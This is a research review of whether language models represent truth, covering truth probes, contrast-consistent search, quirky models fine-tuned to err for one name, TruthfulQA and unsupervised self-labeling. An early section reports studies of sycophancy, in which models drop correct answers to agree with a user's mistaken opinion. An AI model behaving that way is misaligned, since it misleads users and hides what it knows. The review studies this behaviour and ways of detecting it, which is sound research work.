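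The order of learning supports the same conclusion. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière and Jones, 2026) tested the Olmo2 and Pythia models at several stages of training. Models generally learned to track the situation in a story before they could track a false belief about it, and they remained better at tracking the situation. They also tracked beliefs unreliably. The verb "thinks" made them more likely to attribute a false belief even to a character who knew the truth.

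### When the user is wrong

A user who states a mistaken opinion is closer to a fallible labeler than Noor is, because the model has some incentive to agree with the user. To study this, Ying and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. They compared cases in which the model switched to the expert's answer with cases in which it kept its own.

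A truth probe that followed the model's original view would give the abandoned cases low scores and have an AUROC near 1, while one that followed the user's opinion would have an AUROC well below 0.5. Probes trained on the five kinds of statement scored about 0.55, only slightly better than chance. Probes did better on the base models. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on four of the five kinds reached 0.74 in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to make the model represent agreement with a user less like an ordinary falsehood.

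In one dataset, Ying and colleagues also prompted the model to play a dishonest person. They counted a true statement there as a lie, because the user expected a false one. A single probe trained on all the datasets performed well on each of them, including this one. The probe therefore cannot be following literal truth, because it has to favor true statements in one setting and false ones in another. It may instead be tracking whether a statement is what the situation calls for.

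Other researchers have looked for the user's influence directly. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) trained regressions on activations to predict how strongly a model would favor the correct answer over the user's wrong one. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the regressions explained 74% of the variation in this preference. A probe of this kind could succeed just by detecting agreement with the user, whether or not the user is right. To prevent this, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) included cases in which the user was right and agreeing was honest. These made up 29% of the examples that its probe had to classify as not sycophantic.

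The user's opinion also appears to affect the answer through particular attention heads. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) identifies heads that attend to the user's disagreement and are easier to steer than other parts of the network. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that disabling certain heads made models agree with users' errors much less often while remaining about as accurate on factual questions. So the models still had the knowledge needed for the correct answer, but the user's opinion had overridden it. Questions such as "Are you sure?", which suggest no alternative answer, worked through different heads.

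In all of these experiments, the user's opinion is in the prompt or the user has just objected. A labeler's judgment usually isn't revealed in either way, so a probe for it would have to predict answers the labeler hasn't stated, including errors that most people don't share, like the one about the Danube.

### The quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, and he says a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 such tasks, which gave 96 quirky models.

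They then trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. The correct answer and the model's output are the same on Alice's prompts, so the labels don't determine which one the probe should track. The same ambiguity exists between Christiano and colleagues' direct translator and human simulator. On Bob's prompts, a probe for truth and a probe for the output give different answers.

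In the middle layers, the probes usually still tracked the truth when the model gave Bob's answer. In later layers they were less predictable, and some tracked the model's output instead. Those layers still contained information about the truth, however. When Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the final layer using correct labels for Bob's prompts, the AUROC on hard questions was 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. The later layers apparently also contain a strong signal for the answer the model is about to give, and a probe trained on Alice's prompts may pick up that signal instead.

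For this reason, they recommend the earliest layer whose probe achieves at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance. This rule requires no examples of Bob's errors. They scored probes with a version of PGR in which the floor is a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts and the ceiling is a probe trained on Alice's. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, used the activations for both possible answers to each question and recovered 89% of the gap.

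In a harder test, they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. This share was higher for more capable base models and also varied by task. In a few tasks, the models hardly learned to answer differently for Bob, which makes the scores for those tasks unreliable.

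Mallen and colleagues also trained probes to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts and tested them on Alice's. These probes did not simply match the model's output either. Probes therefore seem able to read Bob's rule even when the model is answering for Alice, plausibly because many of Bob's rules depend on simple properties, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not". Such a model represents both the truth and one person's judgment, and the name in the prompt determines which one it outputs.

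It is less clear that pretraining produced both features. The fine-tuning rewarded correct answers for Alice and wrong ones for Bob, so it may have created or strengthened them. A network trained to give two answers to the same question likely benefits from computing both and choosing between them late. Joshi and colleagues' small network, which also learned from truthful and untruthful speakers, contained both answers too. Ordinary fine-tuning on a fallible person's labels includes only the equivalent of Bob's answers, so it doesn't reward the model for keeping Alice's available.

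A comparison of training methods gives weak evidence that pretraining supplied some of the truth feature. Most of the quirky models were trained with a method that makes only limited changes to the weights. When Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead, the share recovered by the best probing method fell from 76% to 69% across the models they compared, perhaps because heavier fine-tuning disturbed what pretraining had supplied. A stronger test would train the probe on the base model, before it has seen either name, and then apply it to the quirky model.

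### Labels that people can check

Researchers train nearly all of these truth probes on statements that are easy to look up, such as statements about which country a city is in. On these statements, truth, popular belief and the labeler's opinion coincide. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts.

Some transfer results fit accepted belief at least as well as truth. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on real facts also worked for claims about fictional worlds, such as Frodo carrying the One Ring to Mordor. That claim is not literally true, because Frodo doesn't exist, but anyone who knows the story would accept it.

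Arithmetic better separates truth from what people believe, because hardly anyone has an opinion about whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) equals 13. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions appeared much later in the network for arithmetic than for simple facts. The directions were reliable mainly for recalling facts and failed when the model had to compute intermediate results. This pattern would appear if the directions tracked what people have written, but also if they tracked truth and the model hadn't finished the calculation or had got it wrong.

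Tests on the quirky models also can't distinguish a probe that follows truth from one that follows what a well-informed person would answer. The hard questions in these tests are hard because, for example, the numbers are large or the city is obscure, but the researchers still know the answers, so both probes would do equally well on them.

Testing these probes on common misconceptions, as in the experiment proposed for the artificial corpus, could rule out that they track popular belief. To rule out expert belief too, researchers would need claims that experts got wrong at the time of the training text and corrected only later. A probe whose output matched the later answer could not simply be tracking expert opinion. The result would be ambiguous if the output matched the earlier answer, because the model may not have had enough evidence to improve on the experts' answer.

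## Unsupervised probes and the features they find first

A supervised probe is trained on labels that specify which feature to find. High accuracy therefore shows that a model represents the feature, but not that the feature is more prominent than others. When several features satisfy an unsupervised probe's training objective equally well, the probe tends to find the most prominent one, so it directly tests salience in a model's activations. Unsupervised probes often find the correct answer first, but researchers have also made them find random words and the opinions of a fictional character.

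### Contrast pairs and the CCS loss

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced the best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It starts from contrast pairs. A researcher writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻), then runs the model on both versions and records the activations φ at the last token.

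The two versions differ in their last word and also in their truth. To remove the difference in wording, the researcher subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations, μ⁺, from each "Yes" version, and the average of all the "No" activations, μ⁻, from each "No" version:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

The difference in truth survives this step because "Yes" is correct for only about half of the questions. A linear probe then converts each version's activations into a probability p that the version is true. Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

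Consistency: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

Confidence: [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The consistency term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gave every version 50% would satisfy it, so the confidence term requires one of the two probabilities to be near zero.

Suppose the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2 for the question about cats. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)², or 0.01, and the confidence term is 0.2², or 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The probe's answer is the average of its two estimates of "yes", (0.9 + 0.8)/2, or 0.85.

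| Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The top two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers, so CCS can sort statements into two groups but can't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both ways of labeling the groups on the test questions and reported the higher accuracy, so their method uses one bit of information from the correct answers.

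### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which covered sentiment, topics, reading comprehension and common sense. They compared it with the models' own zero-shot answers, given without any solved examples and adjusted so that the two possible answers came up equally often. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and the zero-shot answers 67.2%, while a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. These averages exclude the model T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

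The last column below shows how much of the labeled probe's advantage over chance CCS recovered, taking chance as 50%.

| Model | Zero-shot | CCS | Labeled probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% | 41% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% | 79% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% | 42% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% | 62% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% | 81% |

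Most of the average gain comes from T5, and without it the gain would be about 1.9 points. The share recovered was highest in UnifiedQA, which its developers had trained to answer questions. It was just 42% in GPT-J, which had learned only to predict the next token, so it is the closest of these models to a modern base model. Training on question answering may have made the correct answer more prominent than pretraining alone would have.

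Burns and colleagues argue that truth is a salient feature, for two reasons. First, CCS often worked with very few contrast pairs, and sometimes with just one, although the results then varied a lot between datasets. Second, a much simpler method worked nearly as well. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary the most, averaged 70.1% accuracy when applied to the differences between the two halves of each pair.

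Both results show that something close to the correct answer is prominent in these activations. But they come from questions such as whether a movie review was positive, where the true answer is almost always the one people would give. The results therefore fit Collin Burns's own guess that the truth-like features in 2022 models corresponded to what a human would say is true.

One experiment did separate the feature from the model's output. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models. Starting the prompt with correctly answered questions had a similar effect to using wrongly answered ones, so UnifiedQA may have been reacting to an unfamiliar format rather than imitating mistakes.

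### Why the contrast pairs matter more than the loss

PCA's success weakens the case for the idea behind CCS, because PCA has no term for logical consistency. Emmons concluded from these figures that contrast pairs and ordinary unsupervised learning account for most of CCS's performance. Farquhar and colleagues largely agree. In their experiments, CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would.

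Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show why the two methods are so similar. Let X and Y be the readings of the two halves along some direction, after the subtraction step. The variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E is the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when readings are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two readings have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. A pair with readings of 2 and −2 contributes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16, while a pair with readings of 2 and 2 contributes nothing. Searching for variance in the differences therefore rewards much the same thing as the CCS loss.

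Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7B with one term of the loss removed at a time. On five datasets where the full method scored 87–100%, accuracy fell to 60–70% without the confidence term but stayed at 81–100% without the consistency term. The confidence term pulled the probe toward directions along which the activations vary most. The consistency term, which expresses the logic of truth, contributed less, so CCS mostly finds whatever differs most between the two halves of a pair. It is therefore a fairly good test of a feature's prominence but a poor way to confirm that the feature is truth.

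### Any yes-or-no property can reach the lowest loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss doesn't favor truth. Let h(q) be any yes-or-no property of a question q, equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Then:

Consistency: [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

Confidence: [min(h(q), 1 − h(q))]² = 0, because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is 0

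The total loss is zero, the lowest possible, and the probe's answer to each question q is h(q). The property h could be whether the question has an even number of letters, or whether one particular labeler would answer yes.

Their second theorem covers probes that are not fully certain, using a corrected loss that also counts a score near 1 as confident. For any set of questions, replacing each score p with 1 − p reverses the probe's answers to those questions and leaves this loss unchanged. Any probe can therefore be turned into one that gives any chosen set of answers with the same loss.

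The loss can be lower for a probe that tracks someone's opinions than for one that tracks the truth. Suppose a model knows the answers to 90% of the questions and can't guess the rest better than chance. A truth probe that is fully confident on the questions the model can answer, and gives 50% to both versions of the others, has an average loss of 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025. A probe for the views of someone who is sure about everything has a loss of zero, however often that person is wrong.

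These theorems show that such probes exist. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that training will find these probes or that the probes can be linear. Suppose half of the questions end with "banana" and half with "shed". Both members of a pair contain the same word, so a probe that read it directly would score them alike and have a high loss. The probe needs a direction that responds when "banana" appears with "Yes" or "shed" appears with "No", but not to the other two combinations.

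Laurito and colleagues argue that models can represent each such combination along its own direction, and cite some evidence that they do. Subtracting the overall averages removes neither these directions nor the truth direction, because each is positive for half of the pairs and negative for the other half.

### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues then tested whether unsupervised probes find such features in practice. They used Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B and an instruction-tuned version of T5. They trained each CCS probe from 50 random starting points.

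In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing movie reviews. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods' accuracy at judging the reviews fell to chance. PCA and k-means, which sorts points into clusters, detected the random word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. When the task was to identify a text's topic, PCA and k-means still mostly found the correct answer. An instruction-tuned model was also less affected by the added words.

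In another experiment, each prompt introduced Alice, an expert on movie reviews, and included her opinion of the review, randomly set to positive or negative. The prompt ended with the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion but did poorly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it took several in the instruction-tuned model.

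Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe could be detecting whether two words match rather than representing Alice's opinion, since "positive" or "negative" appears once as her view and again as the answer. Another problem is that their prompt says of Alice, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers". A speaker who then says "I think it is positive" is reporting accurately whenever Alice said the same, so a probe that tracked the truth of that statement would agree with Alice too.

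In the experiment that most closely resembled a fallible labeler, the prompt did not state Alice's answer. Alice had to choose between two topics for a short text, and the prompt showed three of her earlier answers. She was right about an album but wrong about two companies, and the prompt explained that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "Company". On new texts about companies, almost half of Chinchilla's CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would be expected to give, while nearly all the probes were accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means usually gave the correct answer, whether or not the text was about a company.

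Matching words can't explain this result, because predicting Alice's answer meant applying her rule to a new text. But the prompt stated the rule and said that she would follow it in the next example. It ended with 'Alice says "Choice 1"' or 'Alice says "Choice 2"', so the literally true version was the one that correctly reported what she would say. Some of the probes that followed Alice may therefore have been tracking truth.

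The result was also hard to reproduce. In T5-11B, the probes mostly learned whether a text was about a company, and in the instruction-tuned T5 they stayed accurate. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other models and found high accuracy in all of them, with no sign that the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead.

### The wording of the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues also tested unsupervised probes without adding a rival feature. On TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, they compared a plain prompt with one that introduced a careful professor who avoids common myths. A third prompt kept the instruction to be literal and careful but left out the professor. On Chinchilla, the probes did poorly with the plain prompt and better with the other two.

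Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral-7B with CommonClaim, a collection of claims that includes many misconceptions. Their results show that wording can change how prominent the truth is without changing how readable it is:

| Method | Plain prompt | Literal prompt | Professor prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on correct labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
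| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |

A probe trained with labels could recover the truth equally well from all three prompts, but PCA, which uses no labels, came close to that level only when the prompt included an instruction to be careful. This is some of the best evidence that a base model can represent truth even when an unsupervised probe finds a different feature first.

It isn't clear what the probes found with the plain prompt. Popular belief is an obvious candidate, but neither study compared its probes' answers with popular belief. The usual scoring method could hide such a result. Suppose every false answer in a test is a popular misconception and every true answer is one that most people reject. A probe for popular belief would get every question wrong, but choosing the better of the two ways to label its groups would change its accuracy from 0% to 100%. To avoid this, researchers could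 use easy questions that nearly everyone gets right to decide which group is "true", and then keep that choice for the misconceptions.

### Many probes score well

An unsupervised method could also look successful because almost any probe would succeed. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, found that probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Like trained unsupervised probes, they are scored using whichever of the two labelings gives the higher accuracy, so they cannot score below 50%. Collin Burns replied that an improvement from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors, and that the success of random probes is further evidence that the correct answer is salient.

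Roger next trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The last probes were almost as accurate as the first, especially in UnifiedQA, where removing the original probe's direction reduced accuracy only from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that CCS finds one of many truth-like directions and that choosing the right one would take at least 20 bits of information.

Burns asked whether these probes were functionally equivalent, meaning that they sorted statements into roughly the same two groups. This is plausible because all 20 probes could be picking up the same signal even though their directions are at right angles. The 20 directions can each have a cosine similarity of 0.22 with a single truth direction, since the squares of the similarities then add up to about 1. That is well above the 0.03 typical of two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions, the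 size of UnifiedQA's activations.

Another of Roger's results supports this reading. Removing the single direction that connects the average true statement to the average false one reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. So the 20 probes are weak evidence about how many truth-like features a model has. A better test would be whether the probes still agree with one another on statements where truth and popular belief differ.

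Roger also found that the probes' scores on new questions were often inconsistent. Their loss was sometimes above 0.20, the loss of a probe that gives every statement a probability of 0.4. The probes could still be accurate because they usually gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

### Attempts at repair

Laurito and colleagues designed cluster normalization to remove distracting features. The method averages the activations of the two halves of each pair, groups similar pairs, and then does the subtraction step separately within each group. It works well when the groups match the distracting feature, for example when one group contains the "banana" pairs and another the "shed" pairs.

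For example, suppose that "banana" pairs differ by 3 along a distracting direction and "shed" pairs by −3, while every pair differs by 1 or −1 along the truth direction. The overall average difference is zero along both directions, so the usual subtraction changes nothing, and PCA's first component is the distracting direction because its variance is 9 instead of 1. Subtracting each group's own average along the distracting direction, 3 for "banana" and −3 for "shed", leaves only the difference in truth.

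The method helped considerably on Mistral-7B:

| Experiment | Method | Usual subtraction | Cluster normalization | Probe trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Alice's stated opinion interfered with the CCS probes less than it had in the original study. Most of Mistral-7B's probes did no better than chance on the reviews, but only a few of them tracked her opinion. In other models, her opinion often did interfere.

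Cluster normalization barely changed the results for the three prompts. Laurito and colleagues say it doesn't address the problem of distinguishing a model's knowledge from the simulated knowledge of a character. The method also depends on clusters that don't follow the correct answer. If the clusters had separated positive reviews from negative ones, the same subtraction would have removed the difference in truth. The method is therefore best suited to distractions that are more prominent than the truth and unrelated to it. A labeler who is right nine times out of ten is a much harder case, because any clusters that follow the labeler's answers also mostly follow the truth.

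Schouten and Bloem replaced CCS's training with a calculation that has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. The calculation ranks directions by how strongly the two halves of a pair oppose each other along them, relative to how much the activations vary along them overall. Where CCS was reliable, the new method was about as accurate. Elsewhere, its accuracy usually fell between those of CCS's best and worst runs. The main benefit is that researchers can see when a dataset contains several strong candidate directions instead of one.

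In COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, the researchers found a feature that ranked above truth, though they had not added it themselves. One question describes someone cutting into a long line and offers "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him" as possible results. CCS averaged 59% accuracy on COPA in Llama-2-7B. The top-ranked direction separated unpleasant answers from pleasant ones, while the next direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. The researchers needed the correct labels to confirm which direction was which.

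Other work extends CCS without trying to fix this problem. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) check whether a probe's scores reverse properly when a harmful statement is negated, and state that improving the probe is not their goal. A probe that tracked a consistent opinion would pass this check as easily as one that tracked the truth.

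### Where the rival features came from

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the feature that competed with the correct answer:

| Experiment | What the probes found instead | Source of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| "Banana" and "Shed" | The random word | Added to each prompt |
| Alice's stated opinion | Her opinion, or whether two words match | Added to each prompt |
| Alice's dislike of companies | Her answer, in almost half of CCS probes on one model | Rule explained in the prompt |
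| Plain prompt with misconceptions | Unknown | Not added |
| COPA | Whether an answer is pleasant | Already in the questions |

The two unplanted cases show that unsupervised probes don't always find truth first, even when nobody has tried to hide it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) similarly reports that, in its stress tests, most methods detected the political leaning of fact-checked statements more readily than their accuracy.

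These experiments don't show that a model of the labeler comes first. Alice resembles the sailor in the earlier table, because the prompt describes her and gives or explains her answers. The prompts give a base model no reason to infer the opinions of a labeler they don't mention. The results are better evidence of how easily a prompt can make one character's view prominent than of which concept pretraining favors.

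Popular belief is a more serious rival in a base model. Researchers could test for it by ranking the directions for plain questions with no character in the prompt, then checking each direction against common misconceptions, as with supervised probes. To test for the labeler's judgment, they would have to fine-tune the model on the labeler's verdicts, then repeat the ranking with questions like the one about the Danube.

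Even then, a search might not find features in the order that fine-tuning uses them. In Qwen3-1.7B, how much a direction varied between "Yes" and "No" was only weakly related to how much it influenced what the model learned from labels.

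## Prompting and self-labeling experiments on base models

Researchers can also test salience through a model's answers instead of its activations. They can change the prompt and see which concept the answers follow, or have the model label examples itself without any correct labels. On questions about common misconceptions, early base models mostly repeated the misconceptions. Newer ones often arrive at the correct answers by self-labeling, but the same method recovers the opinions of a named group about as well.

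### TruthfulQA

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?" They wanted to catch imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" qualified. They also judged whether each answer was informative.

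| Size of GPT-3 (parameters) | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |

A human participant gave truthful answers 94% of the time. The smallest model was more truthful than the larger ones because it gave empty answers, and the largest model was the least truthful. When asked about smashing a mirror, the smallest model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose slightly with size, so larger models mostly replaced empty answers, rather than informative true ones, with popular errors.

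Imitation explains these errors better than odd wording does. Lin and colleagues turned some questions into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, such as replacing a black cat with a white one, and larger models did better than smaller ones on the new versions. They had also discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which lowered its score. But that model still did worse than the smallest GPT-3 model on the 380 questions they wrote without this filter.

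The prompt made a large difference to the same 175-billion-parameter model:

| Prompt | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by a conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary trivia questions (the default) | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| None | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| A blog post | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| An online chat | 47.5% | 23.3% |
| Answers by a careful professor | 58.1% | 21.4% |

The professor's instructions were to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. This prompt cut false answers from about 80% to 42%, but truthful and informative answers rose by only three percentage points. It therefore mainly stopped GPT-3 from repeating misconceptions, and rarely led it to the correct answer. The scores don't show whether GPT-3 didn't know the correct answers or declined because the prompt told it to.

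In newer base models, TruthfulQA scores no longer show a general decline with size. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared 63 base models from 16 families. In many older families, scores fell as models grew to a certain size and then began to rise. For Pythia, the turning point was about 3.5 billion parameters (uncertainty range 2.9 to 13.4 billion). In Qwen3 and Phi, scores rose at every size tested. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that accuracy increases with size in every family tested, but that models with under a billion parameters still score below chance on TruthfulQA. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 22.4%, while guessing would give about 26%.

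Amin attributes part of the improvement to better training data. Phi, for example, was trained on curated and synthetic text. If that text repeats fewer misconceptions, a model could score higher just by imitating it, without any stronger preference for truth over what its sources say. The TruthfulQA questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them.

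### Letting the model choose the labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It takes a set of unlabeled statements and searches for the labels that a base model can most easily predict from one another:

Mutual predictability = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled statements)

Score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

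Here xᵢ is a statement, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability the model gives that label when the prompt contains the other statements with their labels. The weight α usually starts at 50.

The table compares four ways to label four statements, which are, in order, "Lightning never strikes the same place twice," "Lightning can strike the same place twice," "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon," and "The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon." The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are base 2.

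| Labels | What they follow | Probability of each label given the other three | Mutual predictability | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | The truth | 0.90 | −0.61 | 0 |
| True, false, true, false | Popular belief | 0.80 | −1.29 | 0 |
| True, false, false, true | The labeler from the first table | 0.60 | −2.95 | 0 |
| True, true, true, true | Nothing | 0.95 | −0.30 | 2 |

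Labeling every claim true makes the labels easiest to predict, so ICM also needs the consistency term. Among the consistent labelings, the one that matches truth scores highest in this example only because the invented probabilities favor it. The formula itself does not favor truth over popular belief, so the highest-scoring labels are evidence about which concept is most natural to the model.

The wording of the task also hints to the model that the labels concern truth, or at least some speaker's opinion about it, because each item ends with "I think this Claim is", followed by True or False. Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work, that people still have to describe the task.

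Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few statements, typically eight.
2. It picks a statement and gives it the label that the model considers most probable given the others.
3. It repairs any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/T).

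T starts at 10 and declines, which lets the search escape from a bad start and then settle. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. The researchers then prompt the model with the finished labels as examples, or fine-tune it on them, and test it on new statements.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares mutual predictability with a similar total in which the model predicts each label only from the labels before it. The negative of this second total is a description length in bits. The two totals are nearly equal when a few labels make the rest predictable, but different concepts can score highest on each when the set is small.

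For example, suppose that once the model has identified the concept, it gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.90 if they follow the truth and 0.95 if they follow popular belief. Mutual predictability is then higher for popular belief (−7.4 bits) than for truth (−15.2 bits). But if identifying popular belief takes 30 more bits than identifying truth, popular belief takes 37.4 bits to describe in full against 15.2 for truth, so truth has the shorter description. ICM's score therefore favors concepts that the model can apply confidently, and gives little weight to how many labels the model needs to recognize them. The search partly offsets this because it starts with so few labels that the model's default concept can shape the next ones.

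### What ICM found

Wen and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for the mathematics task and 70 billion for the others.

| Task | ICM | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem (from GSM8K) correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% |

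CCS probes reached only 63% on TruthfulQA and 67% on GSM8K.

The TruthfulQA result is the most direct evidence on truth versus popular belief. The false answers are largely misconceptions, so labels that followed popular belief would have scored very badly. Wen and colleagues also ran ICM on the 8-billion-parameter model with all of the starting labels wrong, and accuracy fell only moderately. Those starting labels were roughly the ones that someone who believed the misconceptions would have given. If popular belief had been the more salient concept, the search should have kept them.

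Results on GSM8K show that the model can readily apply the concept of a correct solution. But few people have an opinion about any particular solution, so popular belief is not a competing concept on this dataset.

On the blog posts, five human annotators identified the author's gender correctly only about 60% of the time. Labels that followed what people would guess should have had similar accuracy, so ICM's labels seem to have followed the author's actual gender. This is encouraging because the model did better than its potential supervisors. However, an author's gender affects the wording of a great deal of text, so tracking it helps a model predict text throughout pretraining, while tracking how annotators would guess it helps very little. The facts that matter most for supervision may have less effect on the text a model is trained on.

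Another task compares the judgment of people in general with that of individual labelers. In Alpaca, a set of paired replies to users' requests, one person chose the better reply for each training label, while the test uses the majority choice of four people. A model trained on ICM's labels agreed with the majority 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on the individual choices. The majority's judgment may be more salient than an individual labeler's, but random errors in the individual labels could also explain the difference.

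ICM failed when the target was one person's arbitrary taste. Wen and colleagues imagined someone who always prefers poems that mention the sun. They gave the model pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned the sun, and asked which was better. ICM did no better than chance. Like the labeler's mistake about the Danube, this taste has no obvious source in the pretraining text. The result shows that the model doesn't apply such a preference by default, but the preference may still be easy to learn. A dozen labeled pairs might be enough, because "sun" is an easy word to detect.

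### Random labels do surprisingly well

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested which parts of ICM were responsible for its success. The simplest method put examples with random labels in the prompt. In another, called bootstrapping, the model labeled some statements without help, and those labeled statements became the examples for the next round. The paper also tested enforcing consistency after each round.

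The table shows how much of the accuracy gap each method closed. For prompting, this is the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labeled ones. For fine-tuning, it is the gap between the model before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on correct labels.

| Method | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

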